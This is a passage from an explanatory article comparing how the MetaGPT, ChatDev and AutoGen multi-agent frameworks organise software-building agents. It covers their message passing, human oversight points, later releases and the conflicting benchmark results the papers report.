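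The agents then write a user manual and a list of packages to install for the game. The list has six entries, including Pygame, which the printed code does not use, and tkinter, which normally comes with Python. The installation command in the manual would probably fail because pip cannot install tkinter.

Qian and colleagues shortened the dialogue for print, and the class names change between steps, so the excerpts may come from more than one run. The excerpts therefore cannot show that a single finished game had all these faults, but they show where in the chain each fault could go uncorrected.

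### Prototypes, not products

In the 2023 tests, ChatDev wrote 70 small programs with GPT-3.5. They averaged 132 lines of code in about four files. Each took about seven minutes and cost 30 cents, nearly half of which went on images. The agents exchanged an average of 46 messages per program.

Vague requests led to less discussion and shorter programs, averaging 111 lines. Many of these mostly printed text to represent an interface and had little working functionality. Qian and colleagues advise users to specify the features, rules and layout they want. This somewhat weakens the idea of a software company that needs only a one-line request, since working out the requirements is a large part of a real company's job.

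In their 2023 paper, Qian and colleagues warn that reviewers and testers struggle to find defects in large programs, and that the same request can produce different software each time. The system doesn't check whether the generated code will harm the user's files, so they recommend reading it before running it. In the 2024 version, they conclude that the technology is currently better suited to prototypes than to complex real-world applications.

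### ChatDev today

ChatDev was mainly a simulated software company until January 7, 2026, when its developers released a new version called DevAll, short for "developing everything". OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0* (2026), the project's main page, describes it as a platform on which users build their own teams of agents without writing code. Users arrange the agents on a visual canvas, set what information passes between them, and can follow the run and give feedback.

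According to OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0 Release*, the new version generalizes the old one and has replaced it on the project's main branch. Its ready-made workflows cover software development as well as charts, 3D models, research reports and teaching videos.

The developers keep the original code on a separate maintenance branch. The new platform also includes a workflow file, `ChatDev_v1.yaml`, under game development, with a tank battle game as the sample request. The chat chain is now an optional template that users can run or edit.

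According to its release notes, ChatDev 2.2.0 adds a Python library for running workflows from other programs. It also adds support for OpenClaw, a separate AI agent that can start an existing ChatDev team or put together a new one. A user can therefore let OpenClaw choose the roles and their order, whereas in 2023 the developers fixed both in advance.

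## How does AutoGen work, and can it run a procedure?

AutoGen can run a fixed software development procedure, but a developer has to write that procedure first. MetaGPT and ChatDev come with a simulated software company already set up, so a user can type a request and the same roles start work in the same order. AutoGen provides agents, a way for them to exchange messages and several methods of choosing which agent speaks next. Developers can use these parts to build a similar company, a chess game or a math tutor.

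Wu and colleagues describe AutoGen as general infrastructure and MetaGPT as a specialized solution for one kind of task. When they gave MetaGPT a math problem, it began to develop software and usually failed to solve the problem. AutoGen avoids this because it assumes very little about the task. That also means a developer who wants MetaGPT's procedure in AutoGen has to supply the role prompts, the document formats and the rules for handing over work.

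### Conversable agents

AutoGen's basic unit is the conversable agent, a software object that can receive a message, generate a reply and send it. The reply can come from a language model, a tool, a human or a combination of these. Each agent keeps its own record of the messages it has sent and received.

Wu and colleagues recommend starting with two ready-made agents, which they found sufficient for many problems. The AssistantAgent uses a language model with a general prompt for solving problems by writing code. The UserProxyAgent stands in for the user. It can ask a human for input and run the code the assistant writes.

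When an agent receives a message, it generates a reply and sends it to the sender, unless the message meets a stopping condition. This automatic reply rule keeps the conversation going, so two agents that follow it need no separate program to direct them.

In one example from the paper, the user asks for the simplest form of this expression:

$$\frac{\sqrt{160}}{\sqrt{252}} \times \frac{\sqrt{245}}{\sqrt{108}}$$

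The assistant writes a short Python program that uses SymPy, an algebra library. The user proxy runs the program, reports that it ran without errors, and returns the output, $5\sqrt{42}/27$. The assistant then replies "TERMINATE", which ends the conversation.

Only one language model takes part in this conversation. The user proxy runs a program and returns the result, just as the harness of any single agent does when the model calls a tool. In AutoGen, the user proxy counts as a second agent because it sends and receives messages.

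### Control by prompt, by code or by both

A developer can steer a conversation with prompts. The assistant's default prompt, for example, includes instructions to correct the code if the last run produced an error and to write "TERMINATE" once the task is complete. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models do not follow all such instructions perfectly, and found GPT-4 more reliable than GPT-3.5.

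A developer can also steer it with ordinary Python code that sets the stopping condition, limits the number of automatic replies or replaces an agent's reply function. A custom reply function might make an agent consult a third agent before answering.

The chess application in the AutoGen paper shows why the choice matters. Two players, each a human or a language model, send their moves to a board agent. The board agent uses a model to translate each message into standard notation, then checks the move against the rules of chess. If the move is illegal, the player has to propose another. Wu and colleagues also tried the game without the board agent, telling both players to make sure that all moves were legal, and illegal moves disrupted the game. They reported no error rate for this demonstration, but the reason is clear enough. A prompt makes legal moves more likely but can't reject an illegal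 one, as a check in code can.

Many applications combine the two methods. In the question-answering system described earlier, code runs another search when the model outputs a set phrase. This happened for about 19% of the questions. In a tutoring example, the model can call a function named `ask_for_expert`, which pauses the student's conversation, starts another with a human expert and the expert's own assistant, and returns the final message to the student's assistant.

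Code that ends the conversation when the assistant writes "TERMINATE" does not check the answer first, so the conversation can end with a wrong answer.

### When a human takes part

In AutoGen's original design, human input comes before the automatic reply. A person can therefore read an incoming message and decide whether to answer it or let the agent do so. AutoGen's tutorial describes three settings:

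| Setting | When AutoGen asks the human | Effect on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| `NEVER` | Never | The conversation runs until it meets a stopping condition |
| `TERMINATE` (default) | When the conversation meets a stopping condition | If the human replies, the conversation continues and the count of automatic replies restarts |
| `ALWAYS` | Before every reply | The human can answer, skip or stop, and the limit on automatic replies does not apply |

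Wu and colleagues advise developers to start with `ALWAYS`, even for a system that will eventually run without human input, because this setting helps them find faults in the prompts. Developers can switch to `NEVER` after the system has had some success on a small scale.

Human participation also helped on a geometry problem that none of the tested systems had solved alone in three attempts. The researchers gave each system up to three prepared hints. AutoGen then solved the problem in all three attempts, and ChatGPT solved it in two of three, whether it used its code interpreter or a plugin for the math engine Wolfram Alpha. The hints contained most of the method, including which equation to set up and how to choose between the two possible answers, so the test shows that AutoGen could follow guidance on one problem.

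In a software procedure, a developer could put a human right after the product manager to catch a mistake like the color meter before any other agent builds on it. This is easier to set up in AutoGen than in MetaGPT.

The settings changed when Microsoft redesigned AutoGen. In the newer version, according to Microsoft's *Human-in-the-Loop*, a person can respond during a run through a UserProxyAgent, or wait until the run ends and include feedback in the next request.

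### The three steps of a group chat

The automatic reply rule works well for two agents, but with four, a reply to the sender is not always the right next step. AutoGen's group chat puts all the agents in one conversation under a manager, which repeats three steps:

1. It selects the next speaker.
2. It asks that agent for a reply and collects it.
3. It broadcasts the reply to all the other agents.

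Every agent therefore works from the same record of the conversation, at a cost that grows with its length.

Microsoft's *agentchat.groupchat*, the reference page for version 0.2, lists five ways to select a speaker. The manager can rotate through the agents in a fixed order (round robin), pick one at random, ask a human, ask a language model (the default), or call a function the developer has written.

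Under that default, the manager sends the model a description of each agent and the conversation so far. The prompt presents the task as a role-play game in which the model must return only the name of the next role. If the model names several agents or none, the manager prompts it again, up to twice by default. If that also fails, the manager picks the next agent in the developer's list, so the order of that list can affect the conversation even when the model is supposed to choose.

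The tutorial for AG2, a project that split off from AutoGen in 2024, illustrates model selection with a small arithmetic game. The goal is to turn 3 into 13, using separate agents to add 1, subtract 1, double and halve a number. The manager chose agents that doubled 3 to 6, added 1 to get 7, doubled that to 14 and subtracted 1 to reach 13. This took one step more than necessary, since doubling twice and adding 1 also gives 13. The agent that had posed the problem then repeated the answer, which used the last of the six rounds the developer had allowed.

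### Writing a software procedure

The pseudocode below, in the style of AutoGen 0.2, sets up four roles and a fixed order of work. The tester is a tool that runs the engineer's tests, so it needs no language model.

```
pm        = Agent("Write requirements for the user's request.")
architect = Agent("Turn the requirements into files and interfaces.")
engineer  = Agent("Write or repair the code and its tests.")
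tester    = Agent(tool = run_tests)

def fixed_order(last, chat):
    if last == user:       return pm
    if last == pm:         return architect
    if last == architect:  return engineer
    if last == engineer:   return tester
    if last == tester and tests_failed(chat):
        return engineer
    return None            # stop

team = GroupChat([pm, architect, engineer, tester],
                 next_speaker = fixed_order, max_rounds = 11)
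start(team, "Create a snake game")
```

`fixed_order` follows AG2's advice to define a transition for each speaker. A plain rotation would need even less code, but after a failed test the turn would go back to the product manager, who cannot repair the code. The limit of 11 rounds covers the user's request, the two documents, and four rounds each for the engineer and the tester, which allows three repairs, as in MetaGPT. With a limit of 12, the conversation could end on an untested repair.

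To let a model choose the speaker, the developer changes one setting:

```
team = GroupChat([pm, architect, engineer, tester],
                 next_speaker = "auto", max_rounds = 11)
```

If the program runs without technical faults and no agent ends the chat early, the two versions guarantee the following:

| Guarantee | Fixed order | Model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| The architect speaks before the engineer | Yes | No |
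| The tester runs each version of the code | Yes | No |
| The conversation ends within 11 rounds | Yes | Yes |
| The requirements contain every necessary field | No | No |
| The game does what the user wanted | No | No |

The fixed version controls only the speaking order. If the architect replies "Looks good" and designs nothing, the engineer still speaks next, because the function checks only who spoke last. To reproduce MetaGPT's structured outputs, the developer would have to add code that rejects a document with missing fields.

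The model-controlled version could skip the architect for a simple game, or keep returning to the engineer and never run the tests. But it can also respond to problems the developer did not foresee. If a test fails because two requirements contradict each other, the model can return to the product manager, while the fixed function will send the engineer to repair code that cannot satisfy both.

AutoGen 0.2 also allows something in between, where the developer lists which agents may follow each speaker and the model chooses only among those. For example, the list could prevent the engineer from speaking directly after the product manager. If it allowed only one successor for each role, the order would be fixed again.

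Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat* shows another way to combine a function with the model's choice of speaker in the redesigned AutoGen. The function gives a planning agent the next turn after each specialist speaks, and the model chooses who speaks after the planner. Microsoft advises developers to keep the selection prompt simple, especially for small models. If they are writing several conditions for each agent, they should consider using a function or splitting the task into smaller steps.

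A developer who moved `fixed_order` to the redesigned version would have to change the function's last line. In version 0.2, returning `None` ends the conversation, but in the redesigned version the model then chooses the next speaker, so the team would take another turn after the tests had passed.

Fixing the speaking order also does not control which agents read each message. In *FSM/Speaker Transition Control in Autogen v0.4*, a discussion on the project's GitHub site, one commenter explains that an agent in a group chat always speaks to everyone. The commenter recommends AutoGen's lower-level Core API for strict sequences without broadcasts.

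### A chain of two-agent chats

Developers who want something closer to ChatDev's chat chain can use AutoGen's sequential chats. Two agents talk, AutoGen summarizes their conversation, and the summary goes into the next pair's first message. By default, the summary is the last message.

These summaries accumulate, so a later chat can act on old results as well as the latest one. In AG2's arithmetic example, the first chat adds 1 to 14 twice and passes on 16. The second doubles that number twice and passes on 64. The third should subtract 1 twice, but it receives both 16 and 64 and changes both. The fourth receives four numbers and halves them all, although only one is the latest result.

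In a software project, the equivalent of the old numbers could be old versions of a file. ChatDev removes old versions from its agents' memory, but a developer using AutoGen's sequential chats would have to set that up separately.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Wu and colleagues tested AutoGen on several applications, mostly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both are far weaker than current models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. None of the experiments involved a team that took a software project from requirements to design, code and tests.

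#### Mathematics

The first experiment used MATH, a collection of competition math problems. AutoGen's two ready-made agents solved 69.48% of the 5,000 test problems, and GPT-4 alone solved 55.18%. The agents also used GPT-4, but they could run Python, with SymPy already installed.

The gain of about 14 percentage points therefore reflects both the addition of a second agent and the ability to run code. Most of it may have come from running code, since that was the second agent's main job. A better comparison would give a single GPT-4 agent the same Python tool and let it correct its own errors.

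ChatGPT with its code interpreter came closest to such a baseline. AutoGen did better on a sample of 120 of the hardest problems, but the researchers did not run ChatGPT on the full set because doing so would have taken too much manual work. They also examined two problems closely, giving each system three attempts per problem. AutoGen succeeded in five of its six attempts and ChatGPT in two. The systems also differed in their prompts and other settings, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the second agent.

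Wu and colleagues report that CAMEL failed on most problems mainly because it could not run tools or code, and they conclude that conversation with simple role-playing is not enough.

#### Household tasks and web pages

ALFWorld is a text simulation of a household, with tasks such as putting a hot apple in the fridge. The researchers used GPT-3.5 on 134 tasks. In their two-agent version, an assistant chose the actions and an executor carried them out. It completed 54% of the tasks on average, the same as ReAct, an earlier method in which one model alternates between reasoning and acting. The comparison is only approximate because ReAct used a different OpenAI model.

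Adding a "grounding agent" raised the average to 69%. This agent supplied basic facts about the simulation, such as the need to pick up an object before examining it. It did so at the start and whenever the assistant chose the same action three times in a row. Results improved in all six types of task, with the largest gain, 28 percentage points, in tasks where the assistant had to find and examine an object.

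The result shows that timely reminders helped GPT-3.5 stop repeating errors. It is weaker evidence that adding agents helps in itself, because the researchers wrote the reminders after studying failed attempts, and a few lines of ordinary code could have inserted the same text. If those failed attempts came from the 134 test tasks, the score would overstate how well the reminders work on new tasks.

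The two-agent design showed no advantage in a test on simple web pages. AutoGen succeeded 52.8% of the time across 49 kinds of task, such as opening part of a page and clicking a button. This was 3.6 percentage points below RCI, an earlier method in which a model criticizes its own answers.

#### The Commander, the Writer and the Safeguard

The supply-chain application came closest to a written procedure for coding. Wu and colleagues rebuilt OptiGuide, an existing system that answers questions about business planning, with three agents. If a user asks what would happen if supplier 1 stopped shipping to roastery 2, the agents proceed as follows:

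1. The Commander passes the question to the Writer, which writes code that adds this restriction to the planning model.
2. The Commander asks the Safeguard whether the code is safe.
3. If the Safeguard approves, the Commander runs the code. If it objects or the code fails, the Writer tries again.
4. The Writer explains the result, for example that costs would rise by 10.5%, and the Commander passes the answer to the user.

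Rebuilding the system with AutoGen reduced its main workflow code from over 430 lines to 100. This is good evidence that the toolkit saved programming work, but it does not measure how often the agents succeed. The rebuilt system also had fewer roles, because the Writer replaced a separate coder and interpreter. In a separate ablation, a single agent that both wrote and checked the code was worse at identifying unsafe code.

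In a user study, one expert programmer answered ten questions with OptiGuide and ten with ChatGPT's code interpreter. Each system got eight right, but OptiGuide took about a minute and a half per question and ChatGPT took over four and a half minutes. ChatGPT could not run the specialized optimization software, so the programmer had to copy its code and run it by hand. OptiGuide was faster largely because it had access to that software, which a single agent could also have had.

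#### Choosing the next speaker

The group-chat experiment used 12 tasks written by the researchers. One was to calculate the profit from buying 200 Apple shares at the month's lowest price and selling them at the month's highest, then save the result to a file. The team consisted of a user proxy, an engineer, a critic and a code executor.

The researchers compared this team with a two-agent chat and with the same team using a different prompt to select the next speaker. Under the standard prompt, the model chose the next role in a role-play game. The alternative combined the role descriptions, the conversation and the next speaker's task in a single prompt.

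| Model and measure | Two agents | Group chat, role-play prompt | Group chat, task prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: tasks solved | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5: average model calls | 9.9 | 5.3 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5: failures to stop | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4: tasks solved | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| GPT-4: average model calls | 6.8 | 4.5 | 4 |
| GPT-4: failures to stop | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The role-play prompt solved the most tasks with both models, but by small margins. Each task counted for over eight percentage points, so one or two lucky runs could have changed the ranking. The group chat with the task prompt did worse than two agents, so the choice of prompt mattered about as much as the number of agents.

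According to the paper's main text, the role-play prompt needed fewer model calls than the task prompt, but the appendix figures show the opposite. The role-play prompt needed fewer calls only in comparison with the two-agent chat, which often continued after it should have stopped. With GPT-3.5, the two-agent chat solved eight of the 12 tasks and failed to stop on nine, so it did both on at least five. A better stopping rule might have avoided many of the extra calls without adding agents.

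### AutoGen's redesign and successors

Two separate groups of developers have released several versions of AutoGen. Microsoft first released its redesigned version in October 2024, according to *AutoGen 0.4*, a workshop description for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Microsoft Research officially announced it on January 14, 2025, in *AutoGen v0.4* (2025).

Microsoft said users of the original AutoGen had struggled with its architecture, inefficient API and limited debugging tools. The new version let agents exchange messages without waiting for one another and added tools for tracing those messages. It also replaced the group chat with separate classes, one in which agents speak in a fixed order and one in which a model picks the next speaker.

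Meanwhile, some of AutoGen's original creators had started AG2, a fork, which is a separate project based on the same code. On November 11, 2024, AG2 announced a new organization with open governance. The fork kept the conversable agent and the original group chat. It also used the package name `autogen`, so developers who install that package get AG2's code, not Microsoft's.

In October 2025, Microsoft released a preview of Microsoft Agent Framework, which combines ideas from AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft toolkit. VentureBeat reported at the time that AutoGen would receive bug fixes and security patches but no new features. According to the software company Atlan, AutoGen's last feature release, 0.7.5, came out on September 30.

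Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of Agent Framework on April 3, 2026, and promised long-term support. The framework has ready-made patterns for sequential work and group chat, and it can save a long process so that the process can resume after an interruption. In its migration guide, Microsoft describes the main design as a graph that sends data along set connections and starts each step when its inputs are ready. This is closer to MetaGPT, where a role waits for the documents it needs, than to an open conversation.

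AG2 has also replaced its original design. AG2 (2026) released version 0.13 in May, and version 1.0 came later. According to AG2's *Release History*, version 1.0 introduced a new framework built around a different kind of agent, and the old framework became AG2 Classic.

| Software | Current status |
|---|---|
| Microsoft AutoGen | No new features; volunteers maintain it |
| AG2 Classic (package `autogen`) | Critical and security fixes only |
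| AG2 1.0 and later (package `ag2`) | Active development |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Active development with long-term support |

Since the 2025 announcement, the project page for Microsoft AutoGen, the toolkit that Wu and colleagues introduced, has begun describing it as community managed and directing new users to Agent Framework. Developers can still run the procedure above in AG2 Classic, which keeps the 2023 agents and group chat.

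## How do the three designs differ?

The table compares MetaGPT and ChatDev, as their papers describe them, with the original AutoGen.

| | MetaGPT | ChatDev | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the next step? | The procedure: a role starts when the documents it needs arrive | The chat chain, which sets the order of conversations in advance | Code, a model or a human, as the developer chooses |
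| What does a message look like? | A document with set fields, a diagram or code | Chat in prose and code that ends in a solution | Free text, unless the developer requires a format |
| Who can read it? | Any agent, but each receives only the kinds it subscribes to | The two agents in the conversation; later pairs receive only the solution | Both agents in a two-agent chat; everyone in a group chat |
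| What counts as finished? | Every role has delivered its output; code repair stops when the tests pass or after three retries | The chain has reached its end; a subtask stops after two unchanged code modifications or ten rounds | The conversation meets the developer's stopping condition |
| Do agents run the code? | Yes, with unit tests | Yes, by starting the program | Only if the developer includes an agent that can |
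| Where can a human step in? | At the start, or by stopping the run | At the start, or as the code reviewer | Before every reply, at a stopping point or never |
| What can a developer change? | Roles, document templates, subscriptions | The chain, prompts and roles, through configuration files | Agents, tools, message formats, speaking order, stopping rules |

### Who sets the order of work

Van Duijn and colleagues describe MetaGPT and ChatDev as having a fixed team organization, while AutoGen leaves the organization to the developer. A fixed organization saves users the work of designing a team, but Wu and colleagues doubt that one design suits every task. They suggest using other libraries to build a simple one-way pipeline for subtasks that need no back-and-forth.

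A fixed order also makes runs easier to compare. If two runs of the same request go through the same steps, a developer can compare their requirements documents to see where they diverge. When a model picks the speakers, the sequence of speakers may differ between runs, so a worse result could come from the sequence or from what the agents wrote.

Each paper describes these differences in a way that favors its own system. The AutoGen paper classifies MetaGPT's conversation pattern as static and AutoGen's as flexible. The MetaGPT paper lists requirements documents, technical designs and interface definitions as outputs that MetaGPT produces and ChatDev does not. The ChatDev paper criticizes MetaGPT's agents for following static instructions written by human experts, although human experts also wrote ChatDev's chain.

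### A math problem in a software company

The main drawback of a ready-made procedure is that it may not suit the task. Wu and colleagues gave MetaGPT the same square-root expression that AutoGen simplified with a few lines of Python. MetaGPT's Product Manager responded with a product plan. The plan's goals included high customer satisfaction, and its user stories described easy navigation and good customer support. The Product Manager then compared the product with six rivals, named Product A to Product F. The expression never appears in the printed output, which ends when a human aborts the run.

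Wu and colleagues report that such attempts usually failed, but this was a preliminary test and they give no success rate. The printed run shows that an agent can fill in the fields of a requirements document without addressing the request. The run stopped before any agent wrote code, so it is unclear whether a later role would have found the answer.

CAMEL made a similar mistake through dialogue, so the document format was probably not the main cause. Wu and colleagues gave CAMEL the same problem, with a math solver and a Python programmer as the two roles. CAMEL first rewrote the problem as a request for a program that accepts four integers and simplifies the resulting fraction. The code did not run, and the agents never gave an answer.

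Both systems assumed that the user wanted a program. ChatDev might well do the same, since its first conversation settles what type of program to build, but the AutoGen paper doesn't report testing it. A developer could add an earlier step to check whether the request calls for software. MetaGPT can also run other teams with other procedures, so this limit comes more from its software company setup than from its message pool.

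### How much each team has to read

Agents use tokens when they read as well as when they write, and the three designs differ greatly in how much each agent reads. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose each team writes 10,000 tokens in total:

- **Group chat:** the agents take 20 turns of 500 tokens each and re-read all earlier messages at every turn.
- **ChatDev:** five pairs of agents each hold a conversation of four 500-token turns. Each conversation passes one 500-token solution on to all the later ones.
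- **MetaGPT:** five roles each write one 2,000-token document. In order, they read 0, 1, 2, 2 and 2 earlier documents.

| Team | Calculation | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | $500 \times (0 + 1 + \dots + 19)$ | 95,000 |
| ChatDev, messages within conversations | $5 \times 500 \times (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)$ | 15,000 |
| ChatDev, solutions from earlier conversations | $4 \times 500 \times (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4)$ | 20,000 |
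| ChatDev, total | $15{,}000 + 20{,}000$ | 35,000 |
| MetaGPT | $2{,}000 \times (0 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2)$ | 14,000 |

The gap widens on longer projects. If the group chat runs for 40 turns instead of 20, its agents write twice as much but read about four times as much, or 390,000 tokens. ChatDev's agents would read 120,000 tokens over ten conversations. MetaGPT's would read only 34,000 to produce ten documents, provided that no role reads more than two of them.

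These figures leave out the user's request, system prompts, document templates, retries and any savings from caching. They also leave out the model call that picks the next speaker in a group chat, which reads the conversation too and could add another 95,000 tokens over 20 turns. The MetaGPT figure is probably too low for a real project, because in Hong and colleagues' early tests the model read more than four tokens for each one it wrote, compared with 1.4 here.

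The group-chat figure does not apply to every AutoGen program. A series of two-agent chats that pass on short summaries would come closer to the ChatDev figure. Developers can also keep messages private, as Wu and colleagues did in their chess game, where neither player sees the other's exchanges with the board agent.

An agent that reads less of the team's earlier work uses fewer tokens but can miss a mistake. Suppose a user asks for a snake game that color-blind people can play. The Product Manager records this requirement, but the Architect leaves it out of the design. A tester who reads only the design and the code can't tell that the requirement is missing, while a tester in a group chat still has the original request in its prompt. ChatDev gives its reviewer the request but can lose decisions made during development, as probably happened with the choice of Pygame for the Gomoku game.

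However, giving an agent more text does not guarantee that it will notice the problem. MetaGPT (Hong et al.) and ChatDev (Qian et al.) both filter messages, partly to keep irrelevant material from distracting the model.

### Documents or dialogue?

The best argument for documents is that they limit ambiguity. Every reader gets the same wording, and an empty field makes an omission easy to spot.

Research on games gives this argument some indirect support. Van Duijn and colleagues review a benchmark in which language-model agents have to cooperate. The agents matched or beat specially trained systems in a cooking game where they could see everything relevant, but they did badly at Hanabi, a card game in which every move depends on what a partner knows. The best model answered over 80% of questions about the game environment correctly but under 40% of those about joint planning. A design document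 lets one agent see another's plan, which makes software development a little more like the cooking game. However, the models in that benchmark are now old, and a game is only a rough guide to a software project.

The best argument for dialogue is that it can resolve ambiguity the writer did not notice. When something is unclear, ChatDev's programmer can ask about it, while MetaGPT's roles have to guess or search the message pool for a detail that may not be there.

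ChatDev's agents can fix a problem only if one of them knows or can work out what is needed. The most common problem in its code reviews, at about 35% of the discussions, was a method the programmer had not implemented. Qian and colleagues say this usually comes from unclear requirements and placeholder code. Vague requests therefore caused problems well after the design phase, although the user could have clarified them in a sentence.

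Dialogue can also expand the task. Qian and colleagues found that agents often proposed extra features, such as a graphical interface or harder levels in a game. The researchers consider these potentially useful, but a user who asked for a basic game may not want them.

Conversation also needs some structure. *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming* (Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues, 2026) studies exchanges between a Designer agent and a Programmer agent across 12 combinations of open models, and warns that simply letting agents interact does not reliably produce correct or stable results. ChatDev provides some of that structure by keeping each conversation to a single topic and limiting the number of rounds.

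The choice between documents and dialogue probably matters most before coding begins. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) separates tasks that produce a formal artifact, such as code, from tasks whose outcome depends on the discussion. Syntax and type rules narrow the range of possible programs however well the agents communicate. Requirements have no similar constraint, because compilers don't check user stories.

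MetaGPT and ChatDev become more alike once there is code. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of agents that work through code, describes how agents can coordinate by reading and editing shared files and seeing what happens when the code runs. MetaGPT's Engineer and ChatDev's programmer both do this, whatever form their earlier messages took.

A developer could also combine the two approaches. For example, the Architect might question the Product Manager for two rounds before the Product Manager publishes a revised document. Later communication standards also allow some choice of format. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) examined nine protocols in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* and found that most support several predefined formats, while two let agents negotiate a format during a run. They doubt that any single protocol can be the most versatile, the cheapest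 to run and the easiest to adopt.

### When nobody knows the order in advance

Programmable conversation is most useful when each result determines what should happen next. Suppose a user reports that saved games disappear after an update. The fault could be in the game's code, its database or the installer. ChatDev's chain would start by choosing a type of program, and MetaGPT's procedure would start by writing requirements, neither of which helps to find the fault. In an AutoGen group chat, an agent could read the error log first, and the manager could choose the database specialist or the programmer depending on what the log contains.

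A group chat can also send a faulty requirement back to the product manager, which the standard procedures in MetaGPT and ChatDev do not include. This flexibility depends on the model choosing well who should act next. That choice is a form of joint planning, the skill on which the models in the game benchmark did worst. Van Duijn and colleagues regard roles and interaction rules as support for agents when their own coordination falls short. In the saved-games example, code could require a test after every repair while the model decides which specialist investigates first.

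### Deciding that the work is finished

A program can satisfy any of the stopping rules in the table without doing what the user asked. *Code as Agent Harness* identifies three decisions that shape a review loop: whether the feedback comes from running the code or only from a model's opinion, how detailed it is, and how many repairs the system allows. MetaGPT and ChatDev both run the code, but an error message or a failed test covers only part of the request. EvoMAC, another multi-agent coding system, gives its agents a log of satisfied requirements, unmet requirements and function errors. Such a log could reveal a missing feature in a program that runs without errors, if the list of requirements is right.

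### What people can check, and when

MetaGPT leaves the most convenient records for a human reviewer. A reviewer can compare the requirements with the user's request, and then the design with the requirements, before reading any code.

ChatDev's records take more work to interpret. Qian and colleagues say the chain makes development transparent because people can examine the intermediate solutions, but those solutions can be very short. If the recorded decision is just "Python", a reviewer has to go back to the conversation to find out why the agents chose it.

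AutoGen's records depend on what the developer asks the agents to produce. Wu and colleagues warn that large workflows may become hard to log and adjust, and that without good tracking tools they could turn into unintelligible chatter.

AutoGen gives reviewers a better chance to correct the mistakes they find than MetaGPT or ChatDev does. Hong and colleagues write that people can start, observe and stop MetaGPT "with the highest level of control", but they admit that interrupting a single agent is difficult. ChatDev's human reviewer cannot comment until the design conversations are over.

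In AutoGen, a person can step in right after the requirements or just before the code runs. Stepping in before the code runs matters for safety because, as Wu and colleagues warn, generated code can install packages or make other changes outside the conversation. With human input switched on, a person can read the program before the user proxy executes it. ChatDev's 2023 code, by contrast, tries to install missing packages without asking.

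A person who has to respond at all 20 turns of a group chat may start approving messages without reading them, so more pauses do not always mean better supervision. The same person would probably catch more mistakes with two pauses, one after the requirements are written and one before the code first runs, than with 20 hurried approvals. A developer could build this two-pause workflow in AutoGen and have the agents write MetaGPT-style documents, so the reviewer has something clear to check at the first pause.

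Documents alone may not reveal why an agent made a mistake. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) discusses Claude Research, an Anthropic system whose developers needed records of its runs to work out which part to change when answers were poor. In a software team, the Architect could produce a bad design because of its prompt, a missing requirement or a misread web page. To find the cause, the reviewer needs both the design and a log of what the Architect read and which tools it used.

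## Which framework builds better software?

The MetaGPT and ChatDev papers each compare the two systems, and each reports much better results for its own. The MetaGPT paper (Hong et al.) reports an average executability score of 3.75 out of 4 for MetaGPT and 2.25 for ChatDev. The ChatDev paper (Qian et al.) reports a quality score of 0.3953 for ChatDev and 0.1523 for MetaGPT. Neither paper tests AutoGen.

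| | MetaGPT's test | ChatDev's test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Seven from SoftwareDev | SRDD, a set of 1,200 requests |
| Model behind MetaGPT | Probably GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| Model behind ChatDev | Not stated | GPT-3.5 |
| Judges | People | Automatic measures; people and GPT-4 also compared programs in pairs |
| Main score | Executability, from 1 to 4 | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
| MetaGPT's result | 3.75 | 0.1523 |
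| ChatDev's result | 2.25 | 0.3953 |

The results conflict mostly on MetaGPT. All of its programs ran in one test, but most failed to run in the other. The most likely reasons are that the second test used a weaker model and stricter criteria for whether a program runs.

### MetaGPT's test: seven programs rated by people

SoftwareDev is MetaGPT's own collection of 70 tasks, including small games, image processing and data visualization. Some requests are very short, such as "Create a tank battle game." Others are detailed. The request for a customer database, for example, names the five fields to store, the file to store them in and the libraries to use.

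Hong and colleagues used seven of these tasks to compare MetaGPT with ChatDev. People rated each program 1 if it failed completely, 2 if it ran, 3 if it largely worked as expected and 4 if it was perfect.

| Task | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Flappy Bird | 2 | 3 |
| Tank battle | 2 | 4 |
| 2048 | 1 | 4 |
| Snake | 3 | 4 |
| Brick breaker | 1 | 4 |
| Excel viewer | 4 | 4 |
| Customer database | 2 | 4 |
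| Average | 2.1 | 3.9 |

AutoGPT, LangChain and AgentVerse, three more general agent systems, scored 1 on every task.

Human ratings have an advantage here, because a person can tell whether a game is playable. But seven tasks is a very small sample, and Hong and colleagues do not say how many people rated the programs or whether the raters knew which system wrote each one.

The averages in this table also differ from the 3.75 and 2.25 in the paper's main results. Seven whole-number ratings cannot average to either figure, so the main results must come from a different set of ratings. MetaGPT wins by a wide margin in both sets.

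The seven tasks may have been slightly easier than the rest. Without executable feedback, MetaGPT averaged 3.67 on the seven but 3.36 on all 70. Hong and colleagues give no 70-task score for ChatDev, so it is unclear whether the gap between the systems would shrink on the full set.

More seriously, the raters seem to have judged some programs after someone had repaired them. The paper's appendix lists the corrections people made to 11 programs from the version of MetaGPT without executable feedback. Of the six that scored a perfect 4, four had needed at least one correction. The snake game, for example, had a TypeError, which Python raises when code uses the wrong kind of value.

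Hong and colleagues also counted the corrections each program needed, with each correction covering up to three lines of code. ChatDev's programs needed 2.5 on average, close to the 2.25 for MetaGPT's without executable feedback. With feedback, MetaGPT's average fell to 0.83.

### ChatDev's test: 1,200 requests and three automatic measures

Qian and colleagues built SRDD, the Software Requirement Description Dataset, from software descriptions in four app stores. A language model generated new requests from these examples, and people guided the editing. The dataset covers education, work, life, games and creation, with 40 subcategories of 30 requests each.

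The researchers compared ChatDev with MetaGPT and with GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes a whole program in one step. All three used GPT-3.5 with the same settings, which makes this a cleaner comparison than MetaGPT's. The main score multiplies three measures:

$$\text{Quality} = \text{Completeness} \times \text{Executability} \times \text{Consistency}$$

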